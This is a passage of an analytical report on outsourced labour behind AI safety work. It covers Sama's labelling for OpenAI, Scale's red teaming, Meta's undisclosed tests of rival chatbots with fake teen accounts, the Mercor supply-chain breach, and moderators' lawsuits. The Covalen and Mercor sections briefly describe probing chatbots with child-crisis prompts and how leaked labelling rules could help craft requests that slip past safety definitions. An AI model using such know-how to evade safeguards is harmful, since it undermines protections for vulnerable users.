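Distress, long hours and high turnover could make moderation worse as well as making moderators ill, but none of these studies measured whether distressed workers make more mistakes. One worker in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" judgement. A hardened moderator could, for example, leave up a threat because they had seen many worse ones. Moderators could also remove harmless posts, since other participants said the work had made them more sensitive to danger.

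Filtering images to protect workers can make their decisions less accurate. The same worker preferred to see images unfiltered to understand their context, while a colleague couldn't do the job without turning them black and white. Someone who blurs an injury may not notice that it is stage make-up. Employers could let people choose their settings and check whether accuracy varies by setting.

High staff turnover probably leads to more mistakes, because moderators need practice to learn slang and a long, constantly changing set of rules. Moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied had been in the role for an average of 21 months, compared with 52 months in the earlier online sample. The lower average could also reflect fast growth, and none of the studies compares the accuracy of new and experienced moderators.

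Moderation vendors already hold most of the data needed to find out whether moderators become less accurate after hours of graphic material. They audit samples of each moderator's decisions and know how long each person has worked that day, so they could compare a moderator's accuracy in the first hour of graphic material with their accuracy in the fourth. Comparing distressed moderators with healthy ones would be less informative, because the moderators with the most upsetting queues may also have the hardest decisions.

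In *Organization Matters*, both interviewees who worked for outside red-teaming firms said leaders wanted the defenders to win. One recalled that his boss hinted at this on the fifth day of testing. The other said managers ordered his team to stop after it broke into a weather prediction system. In-house red teamers also described conflict with the people responsible for launching products, so outsourcing was not the only cause. But the accounts from the outside firms weaken the argument that outsiders are free to report bad news.

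### Higher incomes and damaged health

The Nairobi trial and the Kenyan diagnoses concern the same employer in the same city, but they do not contradict each other. The trial began in 2017 and had mostly finished its surveys by March 2020, while the moderators who sued worked on Facebook content between 2019 and 2023. About 270 of the 548 people in the trial's job group worked at Sama at some point. If 4% of those 270 were moderators, in line with Sama's figure for moderation's share of its business, that would be about 11 people. Even if all of them had become seriously ill, the group's average life satisfaction would hardly have changed.

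A good income can also make it harder to leave harmful work. Nearly a third of the trial's control group had no job, so a moderator in Nairobi who resigned to protect their health might have struggled to find another one. Even so, moderation may be better than some other jobs. Half of the former customer support workers in Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators said that the move had improved their wellbeing.

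The trial gives clients a reason not to respond to the health evidence by simply withdrawing work from places like Nairobi, which would remove the incomes along with the harm. Most of the workers in the trial got the higher incomes from tagging images and similar tasks that need not expose anyone to depictions of murder or abuse. For the smaller number whose jobs do involve such material, the contract price should cover the cost of care, including after they leave, since many of the Kenyan moderators were still unwell a year later.

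## Reported cases at vendors to AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about particular contracts for AI safety labour comes from journalists, leaked documents and lawsuits. These sources over-represent failures, because contracts that run smoothly are rarely news and non-disclosure agreements keep their details private. The best-known cases can therefore show what goes wrong and how companies respond, but not how often it happens.

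### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The labels helped OpenAI train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) bases its account of the project on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

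OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers who took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior labellers who checked their work could make up to $2. Sama gave a higher range for take-home pay, $1.46 to $3.74, but would not say which jobs paid the most. The top of that range is about 30% of what OpenAI paid. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

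Higher wages would have cost OpenAI little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so an extra $2 an hour would have cost $32,000 and roughly doubled most workers' pay. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation with investors.

Sama and its workers also disagree about targets. Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller would have a little over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and more than seven at 70. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. If the workers' highest figure is right, they can't have read the longer passages properly, and some of the labels OpenAI used to train its filter were guesses.

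OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling, refuse any task without penalty and see only a limited amount of explicit material. All four workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling sessions were unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to produce more. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers were entitled to individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time. Both accounts could be partly right, because workers with high targets may have little chance to attend the sessions they are entitled to. OpenAI could have asked the workers whether they were able to use the counselling.

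Labellers on the project could ask OpenAI's researchers questions, which was one advantage over moderation at Cognizant, where managers discouraged questions to Facebook. In March 2022 a Sama labeller asked the researchers whether a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous should count as sexual violence. The document in which she asked contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

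In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each. A billing document lists some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama says the original agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" after the work had started. OpenAI calls this a miscommunication and says it never wanted such images. It says it did not open them and so can't confirm what they showed. Sama says its East African staff raised concerns and that it later dismissed employees who had accepted the request without proper checks.

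Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI and delivered the last labels in March, eight months early. The theory of outsourcing gives a vendor little reason to stand up to an important client, and bad publicity may have influenced Sama as much as the images did. Four workers said that managers had given them an explanation other than the images. On 14 February TIME had published an investigation of Sama's Facebook moderators, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

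The labellers had not asked for this protection. When managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again, the workers answered that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". A junior labeller earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit text. Most of the labellers moved to projects that did not pay the extra $70, and the rest lost their jobs. A year later, Sama also gave up its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, eliminating about 200 jobs.

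Other companies still buy similar work in Kenya. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company. He then worked a second job sending people sexual messages while posing as various characters. He developed insomnia and PTSD, but his account can't show which job did more harm. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

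### Red teaming at Scale AI

Leaked documents from April 2025 describe red teaming at Scale AI and its gig platform, Outlier. One worker earned $55 an hour, more than 25 times what a senior Sama labeller could take home, though that rate may not be typical. Scale offered wellness support, but workers could not opt out of a risk category once Scale had assigned it to them.

Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose their own topics in 2022, and OpenAI believed that Sama's workers could decline any task. Scale's rule was stricter. Such a rule has a practical reason, since a client needs people to test how its model responds to requests about suicide or child abuse, and volunteers may be scarce. But Scale could have met that need by asking people which categories they would accept before assigning any. Red teamers could still leave the project. Someone who can earn $55 an hour probably finds other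 work more easily than a labeller in Nairobi, so high pay may protect workers here mainly by making it easier to leave.

Two months later, in June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal raised doubts about Scale's independence because Scale also supplied OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta and did not want it to learn how they build their models. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported within days that OpenAI was leaving. Reuters had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to do the same.

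OpenAI said it had begun to reduce its work with Scale before Meta's investment, because it needed more specialised data than Scale could supply. Forbes had reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months, which supports this. Just after the investment, however, OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that the company intended to keep working with Scale. Meta's investment probably hastened a departure that was already likely. Scale provided only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, so OpenAI lost little by leaving.

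Clients could move to other vendors quickly, which gives some support to Shleifer's argument that competition and reputation discipline private suppliers. But these clients left to protect their secrets. Their departures don't suggest that a client would leave a vendor for testing its models too gently, which the client might not notice and might even welcome. The departures could also make Scale less independent as a tester by leaving it more reliant on Meta.

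Scale also cut its red team in 2025. It may have needed fewer red teamers because clients had left, or because software could generate more of the attacks. The cuts would be worrying if Scale had fewer people working on the same testing contracts, but the cuts alone don't show whether it did.

### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

In June 2026 WIRED revealed that Meta had used contractors to test other companies' chatbots without telling those companies. The vendor Covalen managed the project, known internally as Cannes. Hundreds of people working on it created accounts with false ages under 18, according to The Next Web's summary of the investigation, *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. They sent prompts and pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (where users talk to fictional characters) and copied the replies into spreadsheets.

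One round of tests, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running on 21 April 2026. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many of them written in the voice of a child in crisis. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were about sex or romance.

Meta described the project as "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots safe and suitable for young users. It said it does not use tests of competitors to train its own models. Business Insider had earlier reported on another comparison of rival chatbots, in which contractors rewrote answers from Google's Bard to match or beat ChatGPT's.

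Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts. She said a long project using accounts "masquerading as children" went beyond what people usually mean by industry-standard testing, and that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". All three companies' terms of service forbid this kind of testing. Character.AI said the project had broken its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies.

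Meta and its critics could both be right, though The Next Web argues otherwise. A spreadsheet of rivals' answers might help Meta decide how its own chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager and show where competitors are weak. It is more telling that OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about the tests. If the contractors found a dangerous answer, Meta evidently did not warn the company that could have fixed it. A project meant to protect teenagers in general would have included a way to give that warning.

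OpenAI's terms prohibit all safety testing that it has not requested. As written, this would include tests by a university or a children's charity. Rules written to keep out competitors could therefore also block outside testers, who are more independent than vendors partly because they do not need permission from the company they test.

Former contractors called the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be creating or storing child abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material did not amount to soliciting child abuse images or to illegal obscenity. But the contractors needed such advice while they were writing the prompts. Meta employees might have had easier access to the company's lawyers.

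### Smart-glasses footage and 1,108 redundancies

After Sama stopped moderating content, it kept working for Meta, and its annotators saw footage from Meta's smart glasses. Unlike people who post videos on Facebook, people who wear the glasses may not expect a stranger in another country to watch what they record. Anyone who walks into view has even less reason to expect it.

Meta had faced a similar complaint in 2025 about contractors who saw personal information in users' conversations with its AI. It told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see and instructs them on how to handle personal information. It also said that it allows contractors on some projects, such as tailoring an AI's answers to each user, to see certain personal details.

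Blurring faces before review, or asking users more clearly for consent, would protect users' privacy more than employing annotators directly, since direct employees would still see private recordings. The client has to arrange both the blurring and the consent. Outsourcing adds a separate risk because users must also trust a second company, whose name they probably don't know.

Meta later ended a major contract with Sama, and on 16 April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. The contract had supported a significant part of Sama's operations there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. Its country head, Annepeace Alwala, said that "client programs evolve" and that this is standard in the industry.

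The timing does not prove that the footage led Meta to end the contract. Meta had announced in March that it would replace many outside moderators with AI, but that doesn't obviously explain the decision either, since Sama says it stopped doing moderation work in 2023.

In 2022 Sama could find other projects for most of its three dozen OpenAI labellers. It had far less chance of doing so for the more than a thousand people affected this time, after losing a client that had supplied so much of the site's work. Technology companies lay off large numbers of their own employees too, but a client can't easily move a vendor's workers to another of its teams.

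### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, the marketplace for expert workers, lost control of some of its data in late March 2026 through an attack on third-party software. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and used it to steal login details from a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. They used these details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Either version could send the attackers the passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it.

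The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but many developers use the library. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that it had acted promptly to contain the problem. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The evidence that it obtained personal information is much stronger than the evidence that it obtained clients' secrets.

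| Information | Evidence that attackers obtained it |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive personal data | Mercor confirmed this in a later notice |
| Names and Social Security numbers of over 40,000 people | A lawsuit and press reports describe this as possible |
| 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database | The hackers' own claims, repeated in court filings |
| About three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents | The hackers' own claims, repeated in court filings |
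| Clients' rules for choosing and labelling data, and their training strategies | Press reports describe this as possible |

Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports confirmation that personal data was lost. Clients worried most about their training methods, because a competitor could use them to improve its own models. A leak of labelling rules could also affect safety. Someone who knew exactly which questions about weapons annotators are told to treat as dangerous could more easily write one that falls just outside the definition. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Mercor's data this way, and much of the company's work concerns general ability in subjects such as law and medicine.

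Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its current projects, and Anthropic declined to comment. Bindley (2026) reports in *USA*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article, that the breach drew at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that it used recordings of job interviews to train AI models. Mercor says it strongly disputes these "speculative claims".

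OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all used Mercor, so a single breach there could expose the methods of several competitors at once. A client that did the same work in-house might also use LiteLLM and could be reached by the same attack, but the attackers would then get only that company's methods. The risk of exposing several companies at once comes from outsourcing, or at least from many clients sharing one vendor.

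### Experts, gig workers and rival clients

Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta had not resumed its work with Mercor by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that earlier that month Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion with investors, twice its value in October 2025.

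Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At Sama, the workers on the OpenAI project took home between 11% and 16% of the contract rate by Perrigo's figures, and at most 30% by Sama's. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the Sama percentages are after tax and Sama also had to provide offices, supervisors and benefits. Still, experts with other well-paid options seem to keep a much larger share of what the client pays than Sama's workers did.

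Mercor uses lower-paid workers as well as highly paid experts. On 11 November 2025 it told thousands of people earning $21 an hour on a project called Musen that the project was ending because its scope had changed. Shortly afterwards it offered them places on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, a cut of 24%. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, describes the roles as similar and quotes Mercor's defence that Nova would bring "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Workers would need nearly a third more paid hours on Nova to earn as much as they had on Musen.

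Mercor also works for companies that compete with its largest clients. In December 2026 the founders of Scale and of Micro1, another American AI startup, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive said that these customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian-language article based on Forbes reporting. Scale's founder is not a neutral critic, because he now works for Meta, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

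The practice extends beyond Mercor. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

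An expert who has spent months learning what one developer considers a good answer may use that knowledge on the next project. This is much harder to prevent than a vendor giving one client's data to another, which a contract can forbid. Moderation vendors working for rival platforms could face a similar conflict, but detailed knowledge of Facebook's rules on nudity would be of little use to a competitor.

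### What repeats moderation and what is new

| Case | Familiar from moderation | New or much more serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Sama, 2021–2022 | Low pay, disputed targets, sudden loss of work | A dispute over collecting illegal images |
| Scale and Outlier, 2025 | Little choice about distressing material | High pay for some workers, part-ownership by one client |
| Meta and Covalen, 2025–2026 | Secrecy, contractors left with worries about the work | Undisclosed tests of competitors' products |
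| Meta and Sama, 2026 | Mass redundancies after one client left | Review of private recordings |
| Mercor, 2025–2026 | Sudden end of a project, lower pay afterwards | Possible exposure of several clients' training methods |

Sudden loss of work is the most consistent problem, and outsourcing contributes to it directly. A vendor can protect itself by finding more clients, as Mercor did, but a worker usually depends on one project at a time. Higher hourly pay helps workers save for gaps between projects, but it doesn't make those gaps less likely.

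Clients also pass risk down, much as they do in social media moderation. OpenAI left pay and counselling to Sama and relied on its understanding of what Sama provided. At Covalen, contractors had to pose as children and worry about whether the results were legal. In both cases the client could have kept more responsibility without hiring anyone, for example by setting a minimum wage in the contract or giving contractors legal advice.

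AI companies have a stronger commercial reason for secrecy than social media companies had in moderation, and they reacted quickly when their training methods were at risk. Within days of Meta's investment in Scale, OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving the vendor. Meta had paused its work with Mercor by early April, within about two weeks of the attack.

Clients seem to suspend or drop vendors less often over reports of poor working conditions than over data breaches. The clearest example of a client leaving after such reports is zeroG, a subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa, which ended its business with Sama after TIME's investigation of Facebook moderators. zeroG had earlier wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, so it may have cared more about its own reputation than about the moderators. A client that can suspend a vendor over a data breach could also suspend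 one whose workers can't get the counselling their contract promises, if it checks whether they can.

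## Court cases over who answers for outsourced workers

Clients have rarely dropped a vendor over poor working conditions, so some workers have asked courts to make the clients pay for the harm. Their first obstacle is that their employment contracts are with the vendor, not the client. A company is not usually liable for how a firm it hires treats its staff, and most of the cases below depend on exceptions to that rule. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have found a platform or AI company liable, after a full trial, for harm to a vendor's workers.

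### When a client is responsible

Workers can argue that the client was also their employer. In a test they often use, American federal courts mainly ask who could hire and fire the workers, who supervised them and set their hours, who decided their pay, and who kept their employment records. Who had control in practice matters more than what the contract calls the relationship.

Facebook controlled how moderators judged posts, while vendors hired and managed the moderators. A court ruling on whether Facebook was responsible for them would have to decide which kind of control matters more.

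Workers can also argue that the client owed them a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps not to injure them, even though another company employed them. In California, a company that hires a contractor normally passes responsibility for the workers' safety to the contractor. The hiring company can still be liable if it keeps control over safety and uses it in a way that contributes to an injury, or if it supplies unsafe equipment. These exceptions fit moderation fairly well because the client supplies both the disturbing material and the software that displays it.

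The two arguments can conflict. An employee injured at work in California usually has to claim workers' compensation, a form of insurance, instead of suing the employer for negligence. A Californian moderator who sues Facebook for negligence is therefore better off if Facebook was not her employer, while a Kenyan moderator who sues Meta for unfair dismissal needs to show that Meta was.

Some laws make clients responsible without either argument. California makes a client share liability for the unpaid wages of workers a labour contractor supplies, but only for work on the client's premises or worksite. This could help a moderator in Facebook's building, but probably not one in a vendor's office or an annotator at home.

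Under any test based on control, a client that inspects its vendor's sites and insists on counselling may look more like an employer than one that does neither. Courts can reduce this problem by distinguishing between setting minimum standards for a vendor and managing its staff.

The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Alleged | Settled or decided | Still open |
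| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scola v. Facebook, California | Facebook's negligence caused PTSD | Settled for $52 million without admission of fault | Nothing |
| Daniel Motaung, Kenya | Exploitation, dismissal for organising a union | Meta can face trial | Whether Meta or Sama is liable |
| About 185 moderators, Kenya | Sham redundancy, blacklisting, damage to health | Meta can face trial | Who employed them, whether the redundancies were lawful |
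| 30 former moderators, Kenya | Trauma, abuse, intimidation | Nothing known | The whole claim |
| Telus redundancies, Barcelona | Retaliation against workers who had sued | Nothing yet | Whether the redundancies stand |
| Ethiopian petition, Kenya | Facebook's algorithms spread incitement | Kenyan courts can hear it | Whether Meta is liable |

### The Facebook settlement in California

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts for about nine months through the vendor Pro Unlimited. She sued Facebook in September 2018, alleging that the work had given her PTSD and that Facebook had ignored safety standards it had helped to write. Moderators from other vendors joined the case. They relied on Facebook's duty of care and did not have to show that Facebook had employed them.

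In May 2020, Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement without admitting wrongdoing. It covered about 11,250 people who had moderated for Facebook's vendors in California, Arizona, Florida and Texas since 2015. Each would get at least $1,000. Those with a diagnosis would get more, and those who could prove further injuries could claim up to $50,000. The settlement averages about $4,600 a person before lawyers' fees.

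Facebook also promised to mute videos by default and offer moderators tools to show them in black and white. It would require its American vendors to provide regular sessions with licensed counsellors and tell moderators how to report a vendor that broke Facebook's standards. Facebook could evidently impose these conditions through its contracts without hiring the moderators itself, so it could have imposed them before Scola sued.

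The settlement created no precedent, because no judge or jury decided whether Facebook had been negligent. Moderators outside the four states, including those in Nairobi, got nothing from it.

### The Nairobi moderators' claims

Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*, he alleges that conditions were poor, that pay was irregular, and that he was fired for trying to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him lawfully.

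The larger case began in March 2023, after Sama announced that it was leaving moderation and making all its Facebook moderators redundant. The claimants, who number between 184 and 187 depending on the account, say the redundancy was a sham and a punishment for Motaung's lawsuit. They also allege that Meta told Majorel, the vendor taking over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama, according to a case summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC). Majorel says it alone decided whom to recruit.

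The claimants also want the court to invalidate their non-disclosure agreements. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, they are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. But Majorel's lawyer told an appeal court that the claimants wanted one million Kenyan shillings each in damages, less than $8,000. The two figures presumably cover different parts of the claim.

Whether the redundancies were lawful depends partly on who employed the moderators. If it was Sama alone, their jobs disappeared when Sama stopped moderating on 31 March 2023, but if it was Meta, the jobs still existed and had only moved to Majorel.

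Losing the work also threatened some moderators' right to stay in Kenya. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) includes an interview with an Ethiopian moderator who had been imprisoned and tortured at home and felt he couldn't leave the job. He worked with dozens of other migrants and refugees from elsewhere in Africa. An employer, whether a vendor or the platform itself, has much more power over a worker who may have to leave the country than over a local one.

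### The ruling that Meta was the employer

On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, set the rules and supervised the moderators through software, using the results to calculate their pay. In his view, Sama mainly recruited and trained people, gave them an office and acted as a personnel department.

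Foxglove is a British legal campaign group that supports the claimants. Its *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called the decision the first of its kind in the world, as far as the group knew. Foxglove argued that if the ruling survived the main trial, companies such as TikTok and OpenAI could no longer use their vendors to avoid responsibility.

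The ruling relied on little evidence. Ongaya was deciding only what should happen until the trial, and nobody had shown him a contract dividing responsibilities between Meta and Sama. He had also struck out written statements from Meta and Majorel because the witnesses had not sworn them properly.

He still issued temporary orders requiring Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' contracts going, provide proper psychiatric care and sort out their immigration status. Meta could not give the region's moderation to Majorel unless the existing moderators kept their jobs on terms at least as good. Majorel later said it could not do the work it had prepared for and had laid off more than 200 of its own staff in December 2023. The orders protecting Sama's moderators may therefore have led to the layoffs at Majorel.

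The moderators asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages. Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the court's order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Court-ordered mediation had already failed in October. Hellerstein's article says the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of ignoring their requests for compensation and mental health services.

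In September 2024 the Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's whole ruling. The appeal judges explained in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024) that he had decided disputed facts before anyone could cross-examine the witnesses. They also objected that orders such as the one extending everyone's contracts were labelled temporary but were final in effect.

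The Court of Appeal left it to the trial to decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer and whether the work had made them ill. When Ongaya ruled, the medical evidence before him included a psychiatrist's letter about one person's insomnia, and Sama's lawyer said there was no other medical evidence. Three months after the appeal judgment, the claimants' lawyers filed the psychiatric reports on more than 140 people.

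### What Meta and Sama say

Meta argues that the contracts clearly named Sama as the employer. It says it took no part in the recruitment and was not a party to the contracts, so it could not change their terms or stop the dismissals. It adds that work permits are a matter for the immigration department. Sama accepts that it was the employer and describes itself as a service provider and Meta as its customer. Majorel adds that a court need not infer a second employer when the first admits to being the employer.

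Sama's admission helps Meta more than it helps the moderators. A vendor that wants more work from a client has a reason to accept this responsibility, and their contract may require it to. The admission is therefore weak evidence about who controlled the work.

In April 2026 the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination on these defences, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). In her written statement, she says that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators call these claims misleading. If the system's records show that Meta tracked each moderator's time and accuracy, they would support Ongaya's reasoning about control but not the claim that Meta chose whom to dismiss.

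The court also summoned witnesses for Sama and for Kenya's occupational safety authorities and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. It has joined his case with the larger one but had not set a hearing date when it made these orders.

Another 30 former moderators have brought a newer claim, about which little is known. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. The group is seeking Sh3.6 billion, which is about $28 million, or over $900,000 each. No ruling on these allegations appears to have been published.

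### Why Meta can face trial in Kenya

Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Meta's lawyer said that one of the companies the moderators had sued was American and the other Irish, and that neither had a real or even virtual presence in Kenya. She also said that Kenya's constitution did not bind them.

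Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital services tax. She cited an Australian decision that an American games company did business in Australia because it had many paying customers there, even though it sold to them online. She also pointed out that Sama had brought Motaung to Kenya and that the alleged wrongs had happened there.

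The lower court had already refused to dismiss the larger case in April 2023. Nderi held that it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within Kenya. In Motaung's case, another judge had found that Motaung needed permission to serve court papers on Meta abroad, but let him seek it instead of dismissing the claim. Meta appealed both rulings and lost in September 2024, on the same day that the Court of Appeal set aside the finding that Meta was the employer. Meta must therefore defend itself in Kenya, but the court has not found it liable for anything.

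### The Barcelona redundancies

The Canadian vendor Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018 through CCC Barcelona Digital Services. It laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended the contract. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union, FIST, asked a Barcelona court to cancel the layoffs and order the companies to rehire everyone. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports on the 15 September hearing.

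FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal claims over pay, which varied by working language, and some had sued over psychological harm. The union also rejects the economic explanation, saying Telus still provides services elsewhere in Europe.

Meta and Telus say the reason was economic, since the contract had ended. Meta's lawyer called the relationship with CCC "purely commercial" and denied that the companies formed a "corporate network". That denial matters because Spanish courts can treat several companies as one employer if, for example, they mix staff and finances or have a single management. Buying a service from another company, even for years, is not normally enough.

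The timing can support either side. Meta might have ended the contract because so many workers had sued, or because it wanted to spend less on moderation overall. Telus would have lost the work either way, so the most useful evidence would be Meta's records of why it ended the contract. The court gave no date for its decision.

In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Barcelona court classed the mental illness of a moderator at CCC as a work injury. The decision affected the worker's sickness benefits but did not make Meta liable. It shows that a court can accept that moderation caused an illness without deciding who should have prevented it.

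### The Ethiopian petition

The case over Facebook posts from Ethiopia's Tigray war is different because the claimants never worked for Meta or a vendor. Abrham Meareg is the son of the professor killed after posts about him went viral. Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says false posts calling him an agent of a Tigrayan party have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The two men and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that works on constitutional law, filed the petition in December 2022.

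The claimants allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts. Meta designed those algorithms itself, so the claimants don't need to show that Meta was responsible for Sama's staff. They must still show that Meta owed a duty to people outside Kenya who were harmed by other people's posts, and that the amplification contributed to the harm.

Meta again said it was not registered in Kenya. It also called the dispute contractual under Facebook's terms of service, which send such cases to American courts. But posts can endanger people who have never agreed to those terms.

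The High Court refused to dismiss the petition. As Gathimba explains, it held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook operated a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. Meta had told the court that Sama stopped moderating in March 2023, three months after the filing. If the claimants had waited until the centre closed, Meta would have had a better argument for keeping the case out of Kenya.

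In this case, outsourcing made it easier to sue the client. Meta had no registered company in Kenya, but the court accepted that buying moderation there connected Meta to the country. A platform could avoid such a connection in future by moving its moderation to another country, though it might be sued there too.

The court also found the issues important enough for a panel of judges. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, it was due to consider Meta's objections to new evidence that the claimants want to add. As of early December, the court did not appear to have published a decision. Whatever it decides about the evidence, it will still have to hold a trial on whether Meta is liable.

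### What claimants can recover from Sama

Sama may not have the money to pay if it loses. Citing a letter to Sama's creditors, Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company is winding down and selling its assets. The lawsuits are probably not the only cause, since Sama had lost its large contract with Meta less than seven months earlier. Meta said at the time that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said it paid living wages and provided counselling and medical benefits.

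In a liquidation, a liquidator sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Sama is an American company with a Kenyan subsidiary, so the rules depend on which of the two is in liquidation. In Kenya, lenders with security over particular assets can normally take the value of those assets first. The costs of the liquidation come before employees' recent wages and redundancy pay, which have priority only up to a fixed limit. Damages for trauma would usually rank with ordinary debts, which are among the last to be paid. A claimant would also need a court's permission to continue suing a Kenyan company in liquidation.

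Suppose a court orders Sama to pay the moderators $5 million. Sama also owes its other ordinary creditors $5 million and has $1 million left to pay all of them. Each creditor gets 10 cents on the dollar, so the moderators get $500,000. If the court holds Meta jointly liable for the same harm, the moderators can collect the other $4.5 million from Meta. Liability insurance could also help if Sama had a policy that covers these claims.

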